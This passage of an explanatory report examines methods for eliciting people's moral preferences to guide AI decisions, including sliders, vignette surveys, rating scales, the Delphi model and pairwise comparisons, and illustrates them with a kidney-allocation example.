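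Awad and colleagues then reported previously unpublished data. After thirteen decisions, visitors could choose to explain their answers by setting nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. The results from 585,531 people matched the comparisons on every feature except social status. Visitors had favoured people of high status in the accidents, but on the sliders they asked for equal treatment. The table compares the three methods on the features that matter most to the dispute.

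| Feature | Forced choices in the Moral Machine | Sliders | Questions with an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strong preference for saving more | Towards saving more | Saving more was the most common answer |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Towards the young | About 80% for equal treatment |
| Obeying the law | Strong preference for legal crossers | Towards legal crossers | Equal treatment in one wording, a 53.1% majority for the law-abiding in the other |
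| Social status | Preference for higher status | Equal treatment | 84.7% for ignoring it |
| Gender | Weak preference for women | Midpoint most common | 97.9% for equal treatment, 92.6% for ignoring it |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | Midpoint most common | 88.8% for ignoring it |

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the decisions that visitor had just made. Thirteen decisions about nine features give a very imprecise estimate, and the starting position could also influence the answer. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reviews evidence that people who start from a given value adjust it too little. In one experiment it describes, people who had read that the Mississippi is longer than 200 miles guessed about 700 miles on average, while people who had read that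 it is shorter than 20,000 miles guessed about 10,000.

If visitors adjusted their sliders too little, the sliders would match the comparisons even where people's considered views did not. More than 99% of visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 people, about a third, moved the one that was most often left alone. Most of the final positions for that feature are therefore the estimates from the comparisons. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved. That reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out, because someone who moves a slider may still stop too soon. The result for social status is more convincing because people had to move away from the starting position to produce it.

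Bigman and Gray showed that a forced choice can suggest support for a policy that almost nobody endorses. Gender is the clearest case, and the slider results support their claim there. Awad and colleagues counted gender as a case where their two methods agreed, because the preference for sparing women in the Moral Machine was weak. But even a weak preference would lead a car that always followed the Moral Machine's weights to kill the man rather than the woman whenever everything else was equal.

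Awad and colleagues established that the number of people who choose equality depends on how the question describes it, and that a general demand for equal treatment does not cover every feature. Their case is strongest on obeying the law, where the result changed with Bigman and Gray's own wording. It is still unclear how much weight people give to age. In the question with three answers, people who would give children a modest advantage could choose only complete priority or none, and many of them may have chosen none. The slider allowed a modest advantage but pushed most people towards the young. A new survey could settle much of this by starting the sliders at random positions, or by showing no marker until the respondent clicks.

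An equality option also leaves the car without an instruction. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that equal treatment only excludes certain reasons for a decision. If a car can hit either a man or a woman, it could ignore gender by choosing at random, alternating from one crash to the next, or staying on course. In their survey, the third answer was one of these rules instead of "treat equally", and staying on course was the most popular. A rule that is acceptable in one case may be terrible in another. If a mother and her child are both in the car's path and swerving either way would save one of them, staying on course kills both. A developer who offers a switch for equal treatment therefore also has to ask what the system should do instead.

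### How extra sliders add weight

Developers who find toggles too coarse often want to divide them. The committee member's single slider for dependents could become separate sliders for young children, older children and elderly parents. The split can change the total weight given to dependents even if her view of them stays the same.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described by a total of three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests a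 mechanism similar to anchoring, in which people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little.

Suppose the committee member has 100 points to divide, and on reflection would give 70 to the years of life a patient gains and 30 to dependents. She starts from an equal division and moves only halfway to her real view. With one slider for each consideration, she starts at 50 and 50 and ends at 60 and 40. With three sliders for dependents and one for years of life, she starts at 25 on each. She raises years of life halfway to 70, ending at 47.5. Her real view gives each kind of dependent 10 points, so she lowers each of those sliders halfway to 10, ending at 17.5. Dependents then get 52.5 points in total.

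| Sliders for dependents | Points for dependents | Points for years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

Dependents now count for more than years of life, although her considered view is still 30 to 70. This assumes she adjusts halfway, and the effect would be smaller for a respondent who adjusted more fully.

On/off switches can produce the same result even when the respondent makes no error. If each switch adds one point to a patient's score, a patient with a toddler, a teenager and an elderly parent gets one point when a single switch covers all dependents and three points when each kind of dependent has its own switch. By changing the page layout, the developer has tripled the weight given to this patient's dependents.

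Some of the extra weight may correct an oversight. Weber and colleagues attribute the effect to attributes being more prominent when a question spells them out, and a respondent who reads "elderly parents" may remember a moral claim she had overlooked. To find out how much the layout matters, a developer can give half the respondents the undivided version and compare the totals. If they differ, the developer can show respondents both totals and ask which one they stand by.

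### Check boxes that guide another decision-maker

A living will records the medical treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Most are forms that require little writing. A relative or doctor later has to apply the answers to a situation the patient could not foresee, much as an AI system has to apply a user's settings.

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether such forms help. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate, the person they had chosen to make decisions for them, usually a spouse or child. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group of surrogates had no form. The others read a form the patient had completed, covering either specific scenarios or general values, and some also discussed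 it with the patient. None of the four combinations of form type and discussion significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario. Discussion did make patients and surrogates more comfortable, and more confident that the surrogate understood, when the patient had no earlier directive. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, report that surrogates were right about 70% of the time with or without a living will.

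The surrogates in this experiment had often known the patient for decades, so the result does not mean that more detailed settings are pointless. Fagerlin and Schneider also describe a study in which a living will helped emergency doctors, who had never met the patients, but not the patients' own primary care doctors. An AI system with a new user is closer to the emergency doctor, so a few settings may be worth having at the start even if they add little once the system has other evidence about the user.

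Software can avoid several practical problems with living wills. In one study of 182 patients who had completed a living will before entering hospital, only 16% of their medical charts contained it. In more than 1,000 intensive care discussions studied by Shapiro, families and staff rarely raised the preferences in the patient's directive (American Bar Foundation, 2019). A program can consult a user's settings before every decision.

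The problem of interpretation is harder to avoid. In Fagerlin and Schneider's account, early forms expressed general wishes that were too vague to apply. Later ones were elaborate questionnaires that asked about more situations than patients could understand. Designers then tried a "values history", a record of the patient's broad beliefs, which again required inferring specific decisions from general statements. Even detailed instructions left room for disagreement. When patients had completed a directive about particular therapies, named a surrogate and talked to their doctor, all the doctors were willing to withhold resuscitation, but only 80% would withhold antibiotics and 70% simple tests.

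Detailed forms also preserve answers that patients may later reject. Across eleven studies, people's preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same 71% of the time (range 57% to 89%). An old form may predict what a patient wants now about as well as a spouse's guess, though the comparison is rough. Software makes revision easier if it reminds users what they chose and shows them a recent case where the setting determined the outcome.

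Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that most patients appoint someone to decide for them instead of trying to specify the decisions themselves. Many patients seem to agree. In two large studies, 71% and 78% preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider a living will for patients with a clear situation, a crisis close at hand and specific, strong preferences. A developer can make the same distinction by offering toggles for firm prohibitions and a setting that sends other difficult cases to the user or someone the user names. This setting would suit a kidney committee, which can meet before a decision, but not a car that has a second to react.

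## Asking with vignettes and rating scales

In a vignette survey, a respondent rates particular cases, whereas when she switches on a toggle, she approves a rule without seeing the cases it will decide. The developer infers from her ratings how much each feature of a case matters to her. The standard method is the factorial survey, in which the developer creates the cases by systematically combining features.

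### Building the cases

The developer first chooses the features and the values each can take. For the kidney committee, four features with three values each might look like this.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Dependents | None, a young child, an elderly parent |
| Years of life gained | 5, 10, 20 |
| Drinking before the illness | None, moderate, heavy |
| Time on the waiting list | 1 year, 3 years, 6 years |

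Four features with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible patients. The committee member reads, for example, that a patient has a young child, drank moderately, has waited three years and would gain ten years of life. She then uses a scale from −4 to +4 to rate giving this patient the kidney.

In a real hospital, parents of young children tend to be young, so they also gain more years of life, which makes it hard to tell which feature people are responding to. Among the 81 invented patients, every value of one feature appears equally often with every value of the others, so comparing average ratings shows the effect of each feature separately. If the 27 patients with a young child get an average rating of +1.4 and the 27 without dependents get +0.5, having a young child adds 0.9 points.

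Few people will rate 81 patients carefully, so researchers usually divide the cases into sets and give each respondent one set. NCRM, a British centre for research methods, gives the example of 100 vignettes in ten sets of ten. The developer has to put the sets together with care, because if most of the heavy drinkers are in one set, and that set happens to go to generous raters, the results will understate how much people hold drinking against a patient.

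An average effect can also hide how features combine. The committee member may care about a young child mainly when the patient will live long enough to raise it, so having a child matters little for a patient who gains five years and a lot for one who gains twenty. Statisticians call this an interaction, and interactions quickly increase the number of cases a survey needs. Describing the ratings takes one number for the baseline and two for each three-valued feature, to record how its second and third values differ from its first. Each of the six pairs of features that can interact adds another 2 × 2 = 4 numbers.

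| What the ratings may depend on | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Each feature separately | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Also every pair of features | 9 + 24 = 33 |
| Also every group of three | 33 + 32 = 65 |
| Every combination | 65 + 16 = 81 |

The survey must contain at least as many different cases as there are numbers to estimate, so nine well-chosen patients are enough if features never interact. If some do interact, the interactions will look like effects of single features.

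Somewhat larger selections avoid that error but still leave some interactions indistinguishable from each other. Dülmer (2015) gives a design for four features with two values each, which uses half of the 16 possible cases. Suppose the features are having a child, gaining many years of life, drinking heavily and having waited a long time. In the eight selected cases, the first two features match (both present or both absent) exactly when the last two match. If respondents give extra credit to parents who will live long, extra credit for heavy drinkers who have waited a long time would explain their ratings equally well. A developer would probably guess the right explanation in this example, but would find it harder to choose between two plausible interactions.

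*Putting D-efficiency under the microscope* (Kleinewiese 2020) reports that marketing researchers mostly use the smallest kind of design, while social scientists have usually chosen designs like Dülmer's for practical reasons. According to Kleinewiese's *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, researchers consider designs like Dülmer's sufficient when they know in advance which pairs of features are likely to interact. The developer therefore has to think about interactions before the survey, and the list of decisions the system will make is a good place to look for them.

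Estimating interactions for one person is mostly impractical, because by Dawes's ratio this design would need at least 480 ratings to cover every pair. A developer can estimate them for a group, but only by assuming that its members combine the features in roughly the same way.

### What the description leaves out

Even with four features, the description of each patient leaves out a lot. Outside surveys, people who judge an act usually know who did it, where and when, and they may know the person. *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments* (Schein, 2020) argues that moral psychologists have instead built their theories on responses to "decontextualized, impoverished stimuli". *The Moral Psychology of Raceless, Genderless Strangers* (Hester and Gray, 2020) makes a similar complaint about vignettes with anonymous characters. It argues that asking whether people condemn "shooting someone"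 is very different from asking liberals and conservatives about a white police officer shooting a Black suspect.

Reading about a situation also differs from being in it. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text.

Because respondents fill in what a description leaves out, the estimated effect of a feature can include things the description never mentioned. Suppose the committee member would take off 0.5 points for heavy drinking itself and 2 points for any patient who will neglect the new kidney. The vignette doesn't mention neglect, so she assumes a 50% chance of it for heavy drinkers and 10% for everyone else. The difference of 40 percentage points takes another 0.8 points off heavy drinkers' scores, so the survey's estimate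 for heavy drinking is −1.3. A system that applies this figure to a heavy drinker with years of careful follow-up treatment will penalise him for neglect that his records make unlikely. If the system has a separate penalty for neglect, it will penalise other drinkers for neglect twice.

The developer can add the patient's record of self-care as a fifth feature, but giving it three values raises the number of possible cases from 81 to 243. Telling respondents that every patient will look after the kidney equally well keeps the number at 81. Some respondents won't believe this of a heavy drinker, so it is worth asking a few of them afterwards what they pictured.

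### The number of points on the scale

Psychologists have studied for about a century how many points a rating scale should have. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person rated the same five qualities, such as promptness of service, on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of ratings for eight of the scales, next to a rough calculation of the error in a single answer.

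| Points on the scale | Correlation between first and second ratings | Calculated error, on a range of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 30.6 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 10.6 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 10.4 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 10.0 |

The calculation assumes that a respondent's judgment lies somewhere between 0 and 100 and typically varies by 10 points from one day to the next. Rounding it to the nearest point on a scale adds a typical error of the gap between points divided by √12. On a seven-point scale the gap is 16.7, so rounding adds 4.8, and the total error is √(10² + 4.8²) = 11.1. Going from two points to seven removes almost two-thirds of the error, but going from seven to 101 removes only a tenth of what remains, because nearly all of that comes from the respondent's own variation. If her judgment varied by 20 points, going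 from seven to 101 would reduce the error only from 20.6 to 20.0.

The calculation does not explain why the measured correlation fell at 101 points. People circled a number on the shorter scales but wrote one down on the longest, so the format may be responsible. Respondents also rated the same qualities eleven times in one questionnaire, and remembering their earlier answers may have made the scales look more alike than they are. Still, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, reached a similar conclusion, recommending at least four points and finding little gain beyond seven. Five to nine points is a reasonable choice for a moral question. Moral judgments about unfamiliar cases probably vary more than opinions of a favourite restaurant, which weakens the case for a finer scale.

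Some respondents avoid the end points of a rating scale, which turns a nine-point scale into a seven-point one. Others use +4 early and then have no way to show that a later patient has an even stronger claim. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, tested whether showing the most extreme cases first would prevent this. In 7,895 ratings by 408 students, the results were similar to those from a random order. An open scale, on which respondents could write any number, would remove the ceiling, but it led to more missing answers and other problems. Sauer and colleagues recommend ordinary rating scales and random order.

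People may also mean different things by the same number. Suppose three committee members rate a parent who would gain ten years and a childless patient who would gain twenty. One gives the parent +4 and the other patient −1, another gives them +1 and +2, and the last gives them 0 and +1. The parent has the higher average, 1.7 to 0.7, although two of the three members rated the other patient higher. That result would be reasonable if the first member felt five times as strongly as the others, but she may just tend to use larger numbers. Developers can rescale each person's ratings to the same average and spread, but this removes both differences in how people use the scale and any real differences in how much they care.

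### One case alone or two side by side

The same respondent can also favour different options depending on whether she sees them one at a time or together. In an experiment in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average salaries the students were willing to pay.

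| Candidate | Students who saw both | Students who saw only this one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grades of 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few knew whether 70 programs was a lot. Hsee calls a feature like the number of programs hard to evaluate independently. It has little influence when people judge one option alone, and more when they can compare it with a second option's.

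Hsee tested this explanation by making a feature easier to judge. Another 202 students priced CD players. One player had less distortion and the other held more discs. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with less distortion, but among students who saw only one, those shown the player that held more discs would pay more. The reversal disappeared when Hsee told students that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

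Fairness judgments reverse too. In an earlier experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. It is easy to see that $500 each is equal, but hard to judge whether $600 is a good result without an alternative to compare it with.

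In the kidney committee's case, years of life gained may be hard to judge on their own, as the number of KY programs was. Most people know what it means to have a young child, but few know whether ten years is a lot to gain from a transplant. If so, people will favour parents when they rate patients one at a time, and patients who gain more years when they compare them. A developer who sees different results from the two formats might wrongly conclude that people's views had changed.

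Telling respondents the range should reduce the problem, but it has to be the real range. Hsee and colleagues point out that a 20-point difference in test scores looks larger if people believe scores run from 550 to 650 than if they believe scores run from 400 to 800. Similarly, ten extra years will seem more important if the survey describes gains of 5 to 20 years than if it describes gains of 0 to 50. People who rate a long series of vignettes also learn the range as they go, so years may count for more in their last ratings than in their first. A few practice cases that cover the range would help.

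When separate ratings and comparisons disagree, it is not obvious which to trust. Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments don't settle whether either is reliable. Sometimes separate ratings are clearly wrong. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged sets of dishes alone valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. The dispute between neighbours is less clear, because a comparison may draw too much attention to an extra $100. Matching the survey to the system's task is a sensible starting point. Comparisons suit a kidney committee because it chooses between patients, while separate ratings suit an assistant deciding whether to answer a request, since it usually considers only one case at a time.

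### Delphi

The largest test of training a system on short moral judgments began in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put a language model called Delphi online. Visitors could type in any situation and receive a verdict such as "It's rude". AI2 (2021) reported that people entered millions of situations in the first few weeks.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments from existing collections, made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The number of separate human answers was smaller, because the researchers expanded the collections by attaching contexts to actions, turning statements into questions and automatically reversing judgments. In the main part of the data, each situation had one of three labels (good, bad, or up to the individual) and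 a short phrase, so Delphi learned from a huge variety of cases but a very coarse scale.

Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training. GPT-4, which was not trained on this data and is now several generations old, agreed 79.5% of the time. More training data helped surprisingly little. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of the examples and 93.2% with all of them.

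The high scores also depend on merging "good" with "up to the individual". In the 2022 version of the original preprint, *Delphi* (2021), accuracy on open-ended situations was 93.5% with the two merged and 80.4% with all three labels kept separate. About two-thirds of the three-label errors were therefore confusions between a good act and one that is merely allowed. Jiang and colleagues merged the labels because the boundary between them is often unclear. This is reasonable, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a system that has to distinguish the two.

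Delphi often handled added context well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added context, Delphi's judgments always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount.

Other small changes of wording led to absurd verdicts. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* that the first version rated mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children as immoral. A later version rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that "becoming a robot" was rated bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

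Jiang and colleagues measured one such effect by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi's output denied the right in 1.3% of statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", but in only 0.2% when the wording was "should have the right". Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. Part of the difference may arise because "have the right" can be read as a claim about how the world is. With that wording, the error rate was about 6% for groups defined by income or class, such as homeless people.

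Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires. Delphi rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong. It also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People had given these acts an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi had a label for "up to the individual" that would have fitted, but never used it for these acts. Its labels also had no degrees of wrongness, so the odd acts it called wrong got the same label as serious crimes.

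Talat and colleagues consider any model like Delphi unsafe, however accurate it is. They argue that some of Delphi's verdicts are not moral ones, such as its verdict that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy. They also argue that an average of people's opinions cannot replace the debate through which societies work out their ethics, and that a model that issues moral verdicts promotes norms even if its makers don't intend it to.

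Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes the judgments of particular people, which they do not necessarily endorse. They included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who think no coherent line separates conventions from morality. They also point to evidence that moral systems across cultures have important similarities, but accept that Delphi reflects a narrow group and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. It is hard to maintain that Delphi only describes judgments once its verdicts control something else. In one of their own experiments, they used Delphi to select sentences for a story-writing model, so its predictions acted as norms there, as Talat and colleagues had warned.

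The researchers have tried two fixes. For Delphi+, they selected about 78,000 queries from the public website, had at least three people check each verdict, and added the answers to the training data. This cut the errors on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. DelphiHybrid breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for the judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone gave "mass genocide for greater good" a neutral verdict, and the hybrid gave it a negative one. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on extreme situations that visitors had used to trick Delphi, and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. A developer who can recognise the extreme cases in advance could avoid most of that loss by applying the rules only to them.

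## Asking with pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, the committee member only has to say which of two patients should get the kidney, so it doesn't matter that one respondent uses +4 freely while another saves it for extreme cases. The question has the same form as the system's own decision, and people are able to answer it. Many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed said that adding up weighted features came closest to how they decided, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

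The statistical tools for turning choices into numbers are also old and well understood. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgment in 1927, and Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. Researchers in economics, marketing, transport and health have long relied on choice questions. Flanigan and Si describe comparisons as a dominant way to learn preferences, both for language models and for simpler decision rules.

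### Fitting weights to one person's choices

Suppose the committee member has answered three questions. In each, patient A would gain more years of life and patient B has more dependents. The table shows how probable her choices are under the Bradley-Terry model for three trial pairs of weights. In each pair, the first weight is for a year of life and the second is for a dependent.

| Difference between the patients | Her choice | Weights 0.1 and 0.2 | Weights 0.1 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 1.0 |
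|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 10 more years, B has 1 more dependent | A | 69% | 62% | 73% |
| A gains 2 more years, B has 1 more dependent | B | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| A gains 5 more years, B has 2 more dependents | B | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| All three choices together | | 16% | 22% | 35% |

The last row is the product of the three probabilities above it, and the fitting software searches for the weights that make this product as large as possible. Here the search would never finish, because her answers are all consistent with a trade-off of five years per dependent, so doubling the weights would always raise the product. The best fit would be a respondent who never wavers. Developers avoid this by adding a penalty for large weights or by pulling one person's weights towards those of other respondents.

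Even if she made no mistakes, the three answers show only that she values a dependent at somewhere between 2.5 and 10 years of life. A fourth question could narrow that range a lot or not at all, depending on which patients the developer shows her.

### Choosing the next question

In active learning, software uses the answers so far to pick the next question. A comparison in which A gains 15 more years and B has one more dependent would waste her time, because every trade-off in her range favours A. If A instead gains six more years, her answer will cut the range nearly in half. Three well-chosen questions would narrow it to about one year, if she answers without error.

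One common method asks about the pair that comes closest to a tie under the current weights. Another, called Bayesian active learning, keeps many sets of weights that could explain the answers so far and looks for the question on which they disagree most. It calculates

Expected information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

Suppose only two sets of weights remain, and they are equally plausible. For one pair of patients, both sets predict a 50% chance that she chooses A. Her answer has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss, both under the average prediction and under each set's own prediction. It can't help tell the sets apart, so the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For another pair, one set predicts a 90% chance that she chooses A and the other predicts 10%. The average is again 50%, but each set's own prediction has only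 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her answer should yield about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A method that looks only for ties under the average prediction would treat the two pairs as equally useful.

The case for active learning is strongest when there are many possible pairs and people will answer only a few dozen. It has also worked outside simulations. Participants in a study by Johnston and colleagues tended to prefer the policy based on selected questions to the one based on random questions.

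### When the assumptions fail

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that these savings depend on assumptions that moral preferences may violate. They simulated respondents with known weights on 3 to 15 features, asked each up to 50 questions, and tested the fitted weights on 1,000 new comparisons. They used random questions as the baseline.

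Some simulated respondents changed their preferences partway through the survey, by dropping all features but one, going from one feature to many, or switching to entirely new weights. Until the change, both active methods predicted better than random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead within 10 to 20 answers if the change came early. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. The active methods had chosen their earlier questions to refine weights that the respondent no longer held.

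Other respondents followed a few if-then rules instead of using weights, such as giving priority to anyone under 50 regardless of exact age, but the software still fitted a weighted sum. For these respondents, active learning did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and only slightly better when there were many. Its advantage also shrank when respondents relied on features that the survey left out.

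The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with large errors when respondents had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged the totals, but the advantage mostly disappeared when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

A developer can partly fix these problems by discounting early answers, in case people are still making up their minds, or by allowing features to interact. But most of these fixes require knowing in advance which problem to expect, and answers to questions that software selected to suit one model may be poor data for fitting another. So it seems sensible to reserve some questions for random pairs, which can show whether the fitted weights predict choices in general. The simulated changes in people's views were more abrupt than many real ones, and a survey as short as Johnston's, with ten selected questions, leaves less time for views to shift.

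### How people compare two patients

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues give some idea of how often people break these assumptions. After discussing which features should count, each interviewee compared three pairs of patients and explained the choices aloud. The profiles listed years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In the first pair, two features that the interviewee had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to these pairs. Interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

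Ten of the twenty people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and four people counted waiting time only once it reached that range. For these four, it doesn't matter whether a patient has waited one year or three, but the difference between four and six years may be decisive. A single weight per year would give both differences the same effect.

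Several people ignored any difference that seemed small. One put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. If "close" means less than five years apart, for example, this rule can produce choices that no scoring system could reproduce, even though it looks like a simple ranking of two features.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
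| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X beats Y because their years are close and X has more dependents. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X because eight years is too large a gap to ignore. No set of scores can fit all three choices, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

The weights also changed with the case. One interviewee gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. Two used the patient's age to judge whether any dependents were young enough to matter. When a choice was hard, some people awarded points for each feature, while others relied on a single feature. One said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years".

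Four people changed their minds about a feature while talking. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model fitted to all of this person's answers would blend the two views. Even a firm choice could hide serious doubt. An interviewee who chose a parent over a patient who would live longer added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

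Twenty interviews can't show how common each habit is. People's explanations may also be tidier than the thinking behind their choices, and asking for reasons may have changed some answers. Still, a developer who fits one fixed weight per feature makes an assumption that half of these people contradicted.

### Fitting rules instead of weights

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build such habits into their model. The model first converts each feature into points using a curve that it learns from the person's choices. The curve can be a straight line, which gives the usual fixed weight, but it can also jump at a threshold or flatten out. The curve for one feature can depend on the value of another. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals.

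They fitted a separate model to each of the 55 people in Boerstler's two studies, training it on 70% of the person's answers and testing it on the rest. They also tested five simulated respondents who followed rules from the interviews. The table gives the share of choices that several models predicted correctly.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated rule-followers |
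|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Rule-based model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The rule-based model predicted real people's choices hardly any better than fixed weights did. This fits Dawes's finding that quite different weights often lead to the same choices. The rule-based model's main advantage is that it describes a person's choices in more detail. For one participant, the first dependent counted for far more than the second, and years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. Fixed weights could show neither pattern, though they predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% against 78%).

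High accuracy does not prove that the participant thinks this way, because two models that predict equally well can describe different reasoning. Perhaps the best use of the curves is to show them to the participant, who could look at the one for dependents and say whether a second child should add so little. The model still gives each patient a single total, so it can capture a threshold on waiting time but not the circular choices between X, Y and Z.

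### Priorities about the whole policy

No curve will help if a respondent's priority concerns the policy as a whole. Flanigan and Si call a priority separable if the choice it implies in one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. "Favour my family" is separable because it always means choosing the relative, while "Share the benefits equally" is inseparable because it means choosing whoever has received less in the other cases.

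In their simplest example, a policy has to assign two goods, say two kidneys, and each could go to either of two people. Suppose one person is the respondent's relative, the other is a stranger, and a kidney would benefit either of them equally. The kidneys count as separate benefits, so one person could use both. The respondent cares mostly about equality, with a weight of 0.9, and a little about family, with a weight of 0.1. Equality scores 1 if each person gets a kidney and 0 otherwise. Family scores the share of kidneys that go to the relative.

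| First kidney | Second kidney | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Relative | Stranger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger | Relative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She wants each person to get one kidney. But in a pairwise comparison, she chooses only who should get the first kidney, without knowing what happens to the second. If the second goes to the relative, equality favours the stranger by one point. If it goes to the stranger, equality favours the relative by one point. She has no reason to consider one more likely than the other, so the two cancel out. Her small preference for family favours the relative either way, so it decides her answer. The same happens when the question is about the second kidney.

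The developer sees that the respondent leans towards her relative both times, and builds a system that gives the relative both kidneys. The system's total is 0.10, when the respondent could have had 0.95, so the regret is 0.85.

If her weight on equality rose to 0.99, family would influence her less and her answers would be less consistent. The developer would take this for ordinary noise, because nothing in the answers points to equality. Flanigan and Si's proof that single cases can completely hide a priority applies when the priority cancels out exactly, as equality does here. No better method of analysis would reveal it.

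When a respondent's priorities only partly cancel out, her answers reflect them in a misleading way. Suppose she wants 55% of the benefits to go to one person and 45% to the other. She thinks it is slightly worse for the first person to fall short of their share, so she leans towards that person in every case. A system that follows her answers gives that person everything, though an even split would be very close to what she wanted.

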